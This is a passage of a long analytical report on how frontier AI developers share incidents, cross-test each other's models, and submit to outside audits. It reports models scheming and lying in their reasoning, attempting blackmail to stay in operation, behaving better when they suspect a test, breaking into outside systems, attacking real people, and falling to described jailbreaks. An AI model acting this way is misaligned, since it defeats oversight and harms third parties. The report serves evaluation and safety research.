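| Information sharing | Developers, researchers and governments exchange lessons continuously, usually by choice | Warn other developers that an agent browsing the web may submit forms unless its instructions forbid it |
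| Incident reporting | A developer formally notifies a public authority after an event that meets a set threshold, usually because the law requires it | Notify the authority, if the rules cover an event with so little impact |
| Incident response | The developer contains the damage and repairs the cause, with outside help if necessary | Stop the agent, tell the police that the tip is false and search for similar cases |

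If telling peers about a near miss creates a legal duty to report it, companies will tell them about fewer near misses. The brief also warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if developers have to explain what went wrong before they have worked it out. Anthropic's July disclosure was voluntary, but it had a similar problem because the hurried search missed a case. A developer can avoid much of this conflict between speed and accuracy by alerting the people affected at once and publishing its analysis later. For example, the police could discard Claude's tip without knowing why Claude had sent it.

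The Frontier Model Forum told a workshop at the US standards agency NIST that it takes no part in mandatory reporting. Its brief recommends voluntary channels for near misses and other minor incidents, but its own agreement covers them only loosely. For example, a careless form submission is not an outside threat and hardly counts as a dangerous capability.

This gap matters because developers make similar mistakes. Around the time of the false tip, OpenAI's agents allegedly entered the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face without permission during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic traced its four cases to a misconfiguration that connected a test meant to be offline to the internet. A quick warning from either company could have led the other to check its test environments.

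### Leaks and hazardous details

Each additional company that receives a secret makes a leak more likely. If each company has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 11% with six companies and about 22% with twelve. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the tradeoff in the planned pilot, which would protect more models but also put more secrets at risk.

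The harm a leak can do depends on what is leaked. A leaked jailbreak is dangerous until developers block it, but nobody can take back leaked instructions for making a pathogen. The Forum plans to share some tools privately because they are too hazardous to publish. A sender can reduce the risk further by describing the kind of request to block and leaving out the model's dangerous answer. With less detail, though, the recipient may block the original wording but miss a slight variation.

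Companies also worry about what rivals will learn. A report that an unreleased model has become very good at breaking into networks is a useful safety warning, but competitors also learn from it how far ahead the sender is. In some models of AI races, that knowledge increases the danger. The rules on permitted use offer limited protection, because even if they forbid a company to build a product from a report, the report can still influence how fast its managers decide to move.

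### What would make companies contribute

The Forum's brief recommends learning from aviation and from cybersecurity, where companies have exchanged warnings for decades. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details before it publishes the lessons. Pilots often have less to fear from reporting a mistake than from hiding it, because the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, unless the violation involves a crime or an accident.

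AI companies have no such bargain. Anthropic's disclosure led the police to rebuke it publicly, and OpenAI faces a lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident. Anonymity would also be much harder to arrange. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but companies receiving an anonymous report at the Forum would know it came from one of five others, and the technical details might well reveal which one.

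Cybersecurity's information-sharing centres are a closer match. Banks, power companies and other industries each run centres that pass on warnings about attacks. Members have a reason to take part, because a gang that attacks one bank may soon attack another. Meserole advised Congress to strengthen these and other existing channels before creating new ones. Meserole also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export law, and on when the government might disclose what they tell it in confidence. The Forum believes that companies hold back because they fear penalties, lawsuits and loss of competitive advantage. This is plausible, and the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI fits it, but the Forum has offered no data on which fear matters most.

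Even without those fears, a company might prefer to leave the reporting to others, because writing up a flaw takes work and mostly benefits the other members. Sharing can therefore pose the same dilemma as the extra month of testing. Members could respond by sending reports only to companies that contribute, but withholding a warning about a biological weapon would endanger the public as well as punish the free-rider. It would be safer to send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve extras, such as shared test datasets, for contributors.

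The members would first have to recognise a free-rider, which is hard because a company that reports nothing may be hiding its flaws, may have very few, or may not be looking for them. If, hypothetically, an open company reported something in 60% of months and a secretive one in 30%, a single report would raise a rival's trust from 0.5 to 0.67, and a silent month would lower it to 0.36. In practice, nobody knows how many flaws an honest company should be finding. Rivals can't tell from the reports alone why a company is silent, though they could learn a good deal by testing its models themselves.

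## Testing each other's models

Cross-evaluation lets a developer check some of its rival's claims for itself. Anthropic and OpenAI ran the first major cross-evaluation in June and early July 2025 and published their findings simultaneously on 27 August, as IBTimes UK reports in *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*.

### How the exercise worked

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already on sale. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly, while the other four can write out their reasoning first.

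Each company chose its own tests. OpenAI (2025) used its internal tests with few changes and reached the Claude models through the programming interface that Anthropic offers to any paying customer. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the model. A filter that blocks requests for bomb instructions, for instance, would have hidden how the model itself would answer. This kind of access shows a tester how a model behaves, but not how its owner trained it or how well the owner protects it from theft.

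OpenAI evidently saw at least some of Anthropic's results before publication, because its own report came out the same day and discusses lessons from them. OpenAI does not mention any right for the tested company to demand changes, or any list of tests that the two companies agreed on in advance.

### Results for the 2025 models

The results describe models from mid-2025, which both companies have long since superseded. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 even before the reports appeared.

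The **instruction hierarchy** is the order in which a model should obey conflicting instructions, with built-in policies first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. In one test, OpenAI hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. On a harder version, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models also did best when a user tried over several turns to talk the model out of its instructions. They still made odd mistakes. In one trial, Opus 4 recognised the trick and worked out that it should return an empty answer, but then printed the password while explaining why the answer should be empty.

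**Jailbreaks.** OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways each, such as in another language or in code, for roughly 1,200 attempts per model. The four reasoning models resisted most of them, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied much more often. The Claude models were most vulnerable to questions about the past. When OpenAI asked which tactics for promoting racism had worked "in the past", both Claude models listed some, while o3 and o4-mini refused.

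In a second test, each model played a maths tutor who must not give away the answer. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning on. The most successful trick fooled all but one of the models. It was a calm message from someone posing as a fellow tutor who wanted to evaluate the model's teaching.

**Hallucination and refusal.** OpenAI asked factual questions with web search turned off. The Claude models refused up to 70% of them. OpenAI's models usually answered, so they got more right and more wrong. On short questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so they differed mainly in how often they guessed. Music was the hardest subject for Claude. Sonnet 4 declined 81% of the questions and got 25% of the rest right, while Opus 4 declined 62% and got 50% of the rest right.

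Anthropic looked at a different kind of refusal, where a model turns down a request it should have accepted, and found that o3 did this more often than Claude. In extreme edge cases, o3 refused inappropriately about 4% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Claude therefore refused more often when facts were uncertain, but not across requests in general.

OpenAI tested for scheming by running each model 100 times through each of 13 simulated tasks that tempted it to cheat or lie. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and later found that using it would bring a much better outcome. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least. Opus 4 with reasoning on and o4-mini schemed more, and there was almost no difference between the two companies. Even 100 runs of a task without scheming leave some doubt, because a model that schemes 3% of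 the time has about a 5% chance of producing that result.

OpenAI also noticed a difference that matters for monitoring. When o3 planned to lie, it typically wrote this openly in its reasoning, while Opus 4 tended to avoid describing its behavior as deceptive even when it was deceiving.

**Cooperation with misuse.** Anthropic used Claude-based agents to hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and another agent to conduct 50 longer investigations of each model. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help with simulated misuse. These three gave detailed help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. Opus 4 resisted more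 than GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini but sometimes gave in.

**Sycophancy.** Every model sometimes flattered its user or agreed too readily. In the worst cases, models came to endorse the delusions of simulated users who seemed paranoid. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most, usually after some initial resistance.

All the models would also attempt blackmail to stay in operation if the scenario gave them a clear opportunity and a strong enough reason, but Anthropic was "not acutely concerned" about high-stakes sabotage by any of them. It judged o3 better aligned overall than its own Opus 4, which it probably would not have published if it had been using the exercise as advertising.

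### What the companies learned about each other's tests

The results for o4-mini are the best argument for the exercise. The model looked robust in OpenAI's jailbreak test, where the attacker disguises a forbidden request, but weak in Anthropic's misuse tests, where it often had permissive instructions and the simulated user simply asked. A customer who had read only OpenAI's test would have got the wrong impression. OpenAI may have learned less, since it said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. It was more struck by Anthropic's unusual subjects, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", which it had not prioritised.

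OpenAI also found faults in its own scoring when it ran its tests on unfamiliar models. One jailbreak asked how a landlord could conceal a wish to keep out babies, the elderly and disabled people. The automated grader passed Sonnet 4, which flatly refused, but failed Opus 4, which advised the landlord to judge every applicant by the same lawful criteria. After reading many such transcripts, OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on the 60 questions. Anthropic had a similar problem because it relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results, and Claude may favour the style of its own model family.

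Neither company knew the other's models as well as its own. OpenAI's models accept a separate developer message, but Claude does not, so OpenAI left that message out of the main comparison for the tutor test. With the message included, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75. Most of Anthropic's tests used a text-based setup that went against OpenAI's advice to programmers and may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. OpenAI suggested that standard testing software would make future exercises easier.

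Tests that a company has tuned to its own models cause a subtler distortion. OpenAI's staff had found many of the prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, and then replayed them to Claude. Suppose two models have 100 weaknesses each and share 40 of them. A test built from the first model's weaknesses will expose only 40 of the second model's, even though the two are equally weak. OpenAI acknowledged that this may partly explain why Claude did so well on conflicting instructions. OpenAI had also built its scheming tasks mostly against its own smaller reasoning models.

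The exercise was a fairly weak signal of good intentions. Anyone could buy access to the six models, so an untrustworthy company would have risked little by agreeing, apart from some bad publicity.

### No second exercise so far

Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* mentions that shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use. The terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Both companies said that the dispute had nothing to do with the safety tests, and Anthropic said it would keep access open for safety evaluations. Even so, a tester who relies on a rival's permission can lose it for commercial reasons.

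In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to formalizing the arrangement in a new agreement. A Chinese-language brief on that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the main terms. The deal would have been legally binding and would have given each company programmatic access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. Both would have promised not to keep the other's data.

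OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the contract stage when they abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", according to podcast coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan, who writes for an investment site, suggests trade secrets, distillation and legal liability as obstacles. The first two seem less persuasive for this draft agreement, because the models were already on sale and the testers could not have kept the data. Liability is more plausible, because if a rival warns a company about a danger and the company releases the model anyway, the warning becomes evidence in any later lawsuit. Elon Musk, who has suggested a similar testing scheme, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous".

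By early December 2026, no pair of frontier developers had published a repeat or extension of the 2025 exercise. In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the contacts had been under way for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Such talks are not cross-testing, though they may lead to it.

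One-way testing has continued, since it needs no agreement. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) follows up an earlier study of models from across the industry and describes cases of frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The team includes researchers from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Work like this can reveal a rival's flaws, but the rival hasn't agreed to relax its filters, help with the setup or respond to the findings.

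### Joint tests by governments

Government institutes have tested models together more often than companies have. Their international network began in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by UK AISI, the institute that coordinates the network, lists ten members, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

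The network has run at least three joint exercises. In the first, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers all tested Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, invented facts and ability in several languages. In a later round led by Singapore, institutes tested two open models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. The strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of automated graders both varied by language. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for cyberattacks.

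These exercises were mainly about testing methods. When several institutes run what should be the same test and get different results, they learn that the results depend on details such as the wording of a prompt or the number of attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly missed this benefit because each ran its own tests instead of repeating the other's.

At a meeting in San Diego in 2025, network members agreed that evaluators should define their objectives before testing, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, check transcripts for errors and report how uncertain their results are. They did not settle how much detail to reveal when it could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

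The institutes can cooperate more easily because they have no products to protect from each other, but they depend on companies for access to unreleased models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports in September that the British institute would not get to test new models from either company. The institute did later test a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2.

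### Late results, missing results and suspicious models

Tests of released models come too late to influence the release or any earlier use inside the company. A rival's warning could still lead to a fix, but attackers may have found the same flaw by then.

Selective publication is a problem even if every published number is correct. Suppose a tester runs 20 tests, and a sound model has a 10% chance of doing badly on each through bad luck or poor grading. The model will do badly on about two. A hostile tester could publish only those two, and a friendly one could leave them out. Readers can recognise either trick only if they know the tester ran 20 tests. Control over results is also in dispute with outside evaluators. *OpenAI e Anthropic querem controlar relatórios de segurança da IA* (Antonelli, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing control of safety reports,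 and that evaluators saw a risk to their independence.

The most serious limit today is that models often suspect they are being tested. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI saw this suspicion in the written reasoning of both Opus 4 and o3. The problem has since grown. In UK AISI's tests, the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

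A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that does suspect a test may behave no differently. But tests could greatly understate how often a model misbehaves. As an invented example, suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 20% when it does not. If it is suspicious in 96% of test cases, testers will see misbehaviour in about 1.8% of them. If it is suspicious only 10% of the time with real users, it will misbehave in about 18% of cases, ten times the rate in testing.

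Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they know they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) summarises work in which covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and fell when they added it. Anthropic reported signs that such awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because without that information a rival can't tell how far to discount a good result.

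Testers can't fix this by studying only the runs in which a model voices no suspicion. If a model voices suspicion in 96% of runs, a thousand runs would leave only 40 to study. A model may also recognize a test without saying so. The British institute found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*.

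Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who were not involved in the test. In later simulations, it often reasoned on poor grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even if the model thinks nothing is real. A rival developer can follow the same rule by taking failures seriously and being more sceptical of clean results.

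### A stricter protocol and its costs

The steps below would deal with most of these problems. Several adapt practices that Anthropic, OpenAI or the government institutes already use.

| Step | Problem it addresses | Cost to the companies |
|---|---|---|
| List the models, tests, number of runs and publication date before starting | Selective publication | Neither company can drop an embarrassing result |
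| Test the next model before its release, with outer safeguards on and then off | Results that come too late | A possible delay, and a rival learns what is coming |
| Let the model's owner check the setup on practice questions, but hide the scored ones | Unfamiliarity with the model | Staff time, and a second set of questions |
| Have both teams attack both models for equal time, and repeat some of each other's tests | Tests tuned to one's own models | Roughly twice the work |
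| Measure suspicion, then repeat important tests with it suppressed | Models that suspect a test | The tester needs access to the model's internal workings, or must trust the owner's measurements |
| Use an isolated, monitored system and delete the data afterwards | Accidents and copying | Security staff and slower testing |
| Share the results privately, allow 30 days for repairs, then publish them all with the owner's reply | Selective publication and unfixed flaws | A written record of known dangers |

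Giving a rival early access to a model may disadvantage a developer more than the other steps. The test would shorten the developer's lead unless it ran alongside the company's own final checks. The rival would also see how strong the next model is. The companies could reduce the rival's advantage by exchanging models of similar importance at the same time, though their release schedules will rarely match.

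The European Union's code of practice for AI developers offers a benchmark for how much access testers should have. It calls for qualified outside evaluators to have adequate access, which can include a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safety measures (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Apollo Research (2026), a testing organisation, argues that models' awareness of being tested undermines the evidence from tests and becomes harder to detect as models improve. This strengthens the case for examining their internal activity. But a company might reasonably grant such access to an outside auditor and refuse it to its closest competitor. The company could instead run the measurements its competitor requests while an auditor watches.

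It is easy to underestimate how much time and work secure testing takes. After the July incident, the British institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests, and could resume most of its work only around the end of September, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A developer that hosts a rival's model with the safeguards off would need similar protection and would be responsible for any accident.

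Anthropic and OpenAI failed to agree on a much less demanding deal, so they are unlikely to adopt the whole protocol at once. They could start by testing only released models, listing the tests in advance, checking each other's setups and publishing every result. These steps require no access to secrets, and an honest company should find most of them easy. But a refusal would be hard to interpret, because even an honest company might refuse on the advice of a lawyer worried about the written record.

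## Disclosure and outside checks that a rival can believe

A developer that won't let a competitor test its models can still publish information about them or let a neutral party inspect the company. The competitor needs claims it can check, because a careless company would also say that it was careful.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a statement that could turn out to be false and whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and arguments. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to qualify. "We ran this test 500 times on the model now on sale, and it gave dangerous help twice" qualifies because a customer can repeat the test. The same claim about an unreleased model is just as precise, but a competitor can't check it unless someone independent sees the model or the records.

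"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposes ten mechanisms for checking AI developers' claims. The institutional ones are outside audits, red teaming, bounties for people who find flaws, and incident sharing. The software ones are audit trails (records of how a system was built and used), interpretability research into a model's internal workings, and training methods that protect privacy. The hardware ones are secure chips, precise measurement of computing power, and more computing power for academics, who could then check the industry's claims.

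Several of these measures are now in use. Developers red-team their models, and members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange warnings. Anthropic could search its past transcripts for misbehaviour only because it had kept an audit trail. Outside auditing has changed the most since 2020, when Brundage and colleagues recommended only a task force to study how to conduct and fund it.

### What developers publish about themselves

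In a system card, a developer publishes the results of its own tests on a model. This is the easiest form of disclosure to fake. Once the model is on sale, a competitor can repeat some of the tests, so inventing a score is risky. But the competitor can't see the tests the developer left out, or the models that never leave the company.

In February 2026 Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these reports assess the overall risk from the company's public models, and from internal models that could add significant risk, and explain why the company decided to go ahead. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that did this in a structured way. But they objected that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", since it judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Its policy requires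 an outside review only if a model is extremely capable and the report is heavily redacted.

A risk report is most convincing when it includes facts that embarrass the company. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's 186-page report, highlights Anthropic's admission that it failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous material. Anthropic also raised its ratings for two of the four kinds of risk, though neither rose above "low". A company that cared only about its image would probably have kept quiet about the gap, but this admission doesn't prove that Anthropic disclosed every problem.

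### An outside review in practice

A reviewer who has seen the unredacted report is harder to mislead. Anthropic first tried this kind of review with a report on its summer 2025 models, which it released with a review by METR. The two have often disagreed since. In March, METR (2026) found weak reasoning in several parts of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. In May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. For the May review, METR read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

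METR's next review went much deeper. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

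In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

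The review also exposed a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was defensible, but a competitor who relied on it would have felt safer than Anthropic's own analysis justified. Testing the company's public models would not have revealed the difference.

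METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of what METR had found most informative, so readers got the conclusions without most of the evidence. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold details that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the facts most likely to convince a competitor may also be the ones that would help it catch up.

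The competitor therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is easier if METR has also worked with the competitor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and decided which of its secrets METR could publish, but none had editorial control. All four took part in the same exercise, so no company had to open itself to scrutiny alone.

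### Evaluators inside OpenAI

After Anthropic pledged in September to give outside evaluators standing access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" too. Later that month OpenAI published principles for such assessments, which include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire.

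Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. Mowshowitz quotes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The table compares the agreements with METR's work at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
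| Time | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Private risk report, internal data, about fifteen interviews | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with their raw reasoning and selected safety tests |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |

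The ban on publishing results about internal-only models keeps a rival from learning what it would most like to know. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone besides the company's managers will see them. It will also publicly report which access requests OpenAI refused.

Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz welcomes the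 pilot but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a competitor should not treat it as an independent audit.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

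Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. As Von Arx put it, "They help you find your blind spots." In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely employees can give that guidance.

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The Journal later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

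ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and in public posts. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told he had been fired for how he did it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said that he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI answered on 9 October that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work required a high degree of trust.

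OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers shared or who received it, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share. A company also needs to enforce confidentiality, or it will be reluctant to let evaluators in.

But even a justified dismissal can frighten other employees if they don't know what they may say. The researchers warned in their letter that this was already happening. If employees tell METR less, METR will find fewer problems, and its favourable reports will be weaker evidence that OpenAI is careful. There were already doubts about how much METR had seen. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why OpenAI had given METR and another research group, Redwood, data from only a limited period, and whether OpenAI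 had refused any of METR's requests.

Under the November agreements, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo Research also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Employees now have clearer rules about which conversations are safe, but those with a complaint about management may not want OpenAI involved.

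### Evidence from computing hardware

Evaluators can miss a project that nobody tells them about, but training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so records from the chips could reveal it. Brundage and colleagues proposed that at least one developer measure the computing power used by a single project in great detail, to find out whether others could do the same.

The measurements would have to be precise. A company that runs 100,000 chips for 90 days uses 216 million chip-hours. If tamper-proof meters failed to account for 5% of them, the company could use the missing 10.8 million chip-hours to run a hidden project on 5,000 chips for the full 90 days. If the gap were only 1%, the hidden project could use at most 1,000 chips over the same period.

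Such records would let a rival check, without seeing any code or data, whether a company had kept a promise not to start a large training run. The rival would learn nothing about the safeguards on the finished model, and it could still miss chips the company had rented elsewhere under another name.

### Brundage's case for credible signals

Miles Brundage, one of the lead authors of the 2020 proposals, later applied the reasoning of the assurance game to governments as well as companies. Without credible evidence that their rivals are benign, both will cut corners on safety, according to Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. By "benign" Brundage means that a developer poses no significant danger to third parties, and outsiders would need high confidence that:

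- the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others to cause one, or let thieves steal technology that they could use to cause one
- its statements about testing and reducing risks are complete and accurate
- its statements about how people use its technology, and what it forbids, are complete and accurate
- it has no plans to harm others, and outsiders would notice early enough to act if that changed.

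Brundage thought that no pre-release model testing had come close to this standard. METR's work at Anthropic provides some evidence on the first two points, though the August wording was incomplete. Evaluators who study models and test results will learn much less about a company's plans.

The signals would also have serious drawbacks for the company sending them. Proof of good conduct can reveal trade secrets, users' private data or details that help thieves. It may also require a company to give up options it wants to keep. Brundage suggests several ways to limit these drawbacks. Neutral auditors could vouch for a claim without releasing the evidence. Rivals could exchange information in small, reciprocal steps. A law could require every company to disclose the same facts, so that none puts itself at a disadvantage by disclosing first.

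Brundage would also pay whistleblowers who expose false claims, such as a company showing auditors a different model from the one it uses. If 20 employees know about a deception and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If a reward doubles each person's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report rises to 88%, which might deter the company. A badly designed scheme could encourage people to leak secrets or invent misconduct, and employees who report would need protection from retaliation.

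### Dependence on access, and rewards for good reporting

Evaluators who take no payment from a company still need its permission to get access again. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027, but the details are not yet final. Evaluators may also have to take a company's word for things they can't check. For example, METR's confidence in the results of its 2025 GPT-5 assessment depended partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

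A favourable report can be nearly useless to a rival if the company being evaluated controls the evaluators' access. Suppose evaluators with free access would approve 90% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones. A favourable report would then raise a rival's trust from 0.5 to 0.82. If careless companies could steer evaluators away from problems and get approved 60% of the time, the report would raise trust only to 0.60, below the 2/3 needed in the assurance game.

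METR's record is somewhat reassuring. It criticised Anthropic's reports in March and May, and in August Anthropic still gave it eleven weeks of access. So criticism does not always end a relationship, although there is no such record for evaluators that companies never invited. Anthropic could also make more use of the checks it already has. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it. An outside body with government backing and the power to impose sanctions would be more independent. Brundage and colleagues list this among the possible forms of auditing.

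Disclosure can also reward a good-looking report more than good conduct. Suppose two companies have the same ten flaws. If one searches hard and publishes the eight it finds, while the other barely looks and publishes one, the careless company seems safer. A developer can also fully disclose a danger and release the model anyway. Williams and Freund expect that a report admitting an unacceptable risk while justifying the release would attract less attention than a broken promise to pause.

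When a company accurately reports bad news about itself, a rival still learns something useful, which is not to count on that company's caution. To reward good conduct as well as disclosure, outsiders would need to follow up on what a company admits. With Anthropic's eleven-month gap, a reviewer could check how quickly the company fixed the gap after discovering it, and whether its other filters had the same fault.

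## Common standards and the spread of safety practice

Anthropic failed to notice a gap in its filters for eleven months. Outsiders can't judge how serious that failure was, because AI developers have no common rule on how often to check a filter. A common standard would give outsiders a basis for judging, and it would help rivals recognise when a company has broken their trust. Until the industry agrees on how much testing is enough, a company can quietly cut its testing by a tenth and still call itself careful.

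### How one company's practice reaches another

Standards often begin as one company's practice, and publishing that practice is the easiest way to spread it. Any competitor can use a published method the same day, including a Chinese company that belongs to no American industry body.
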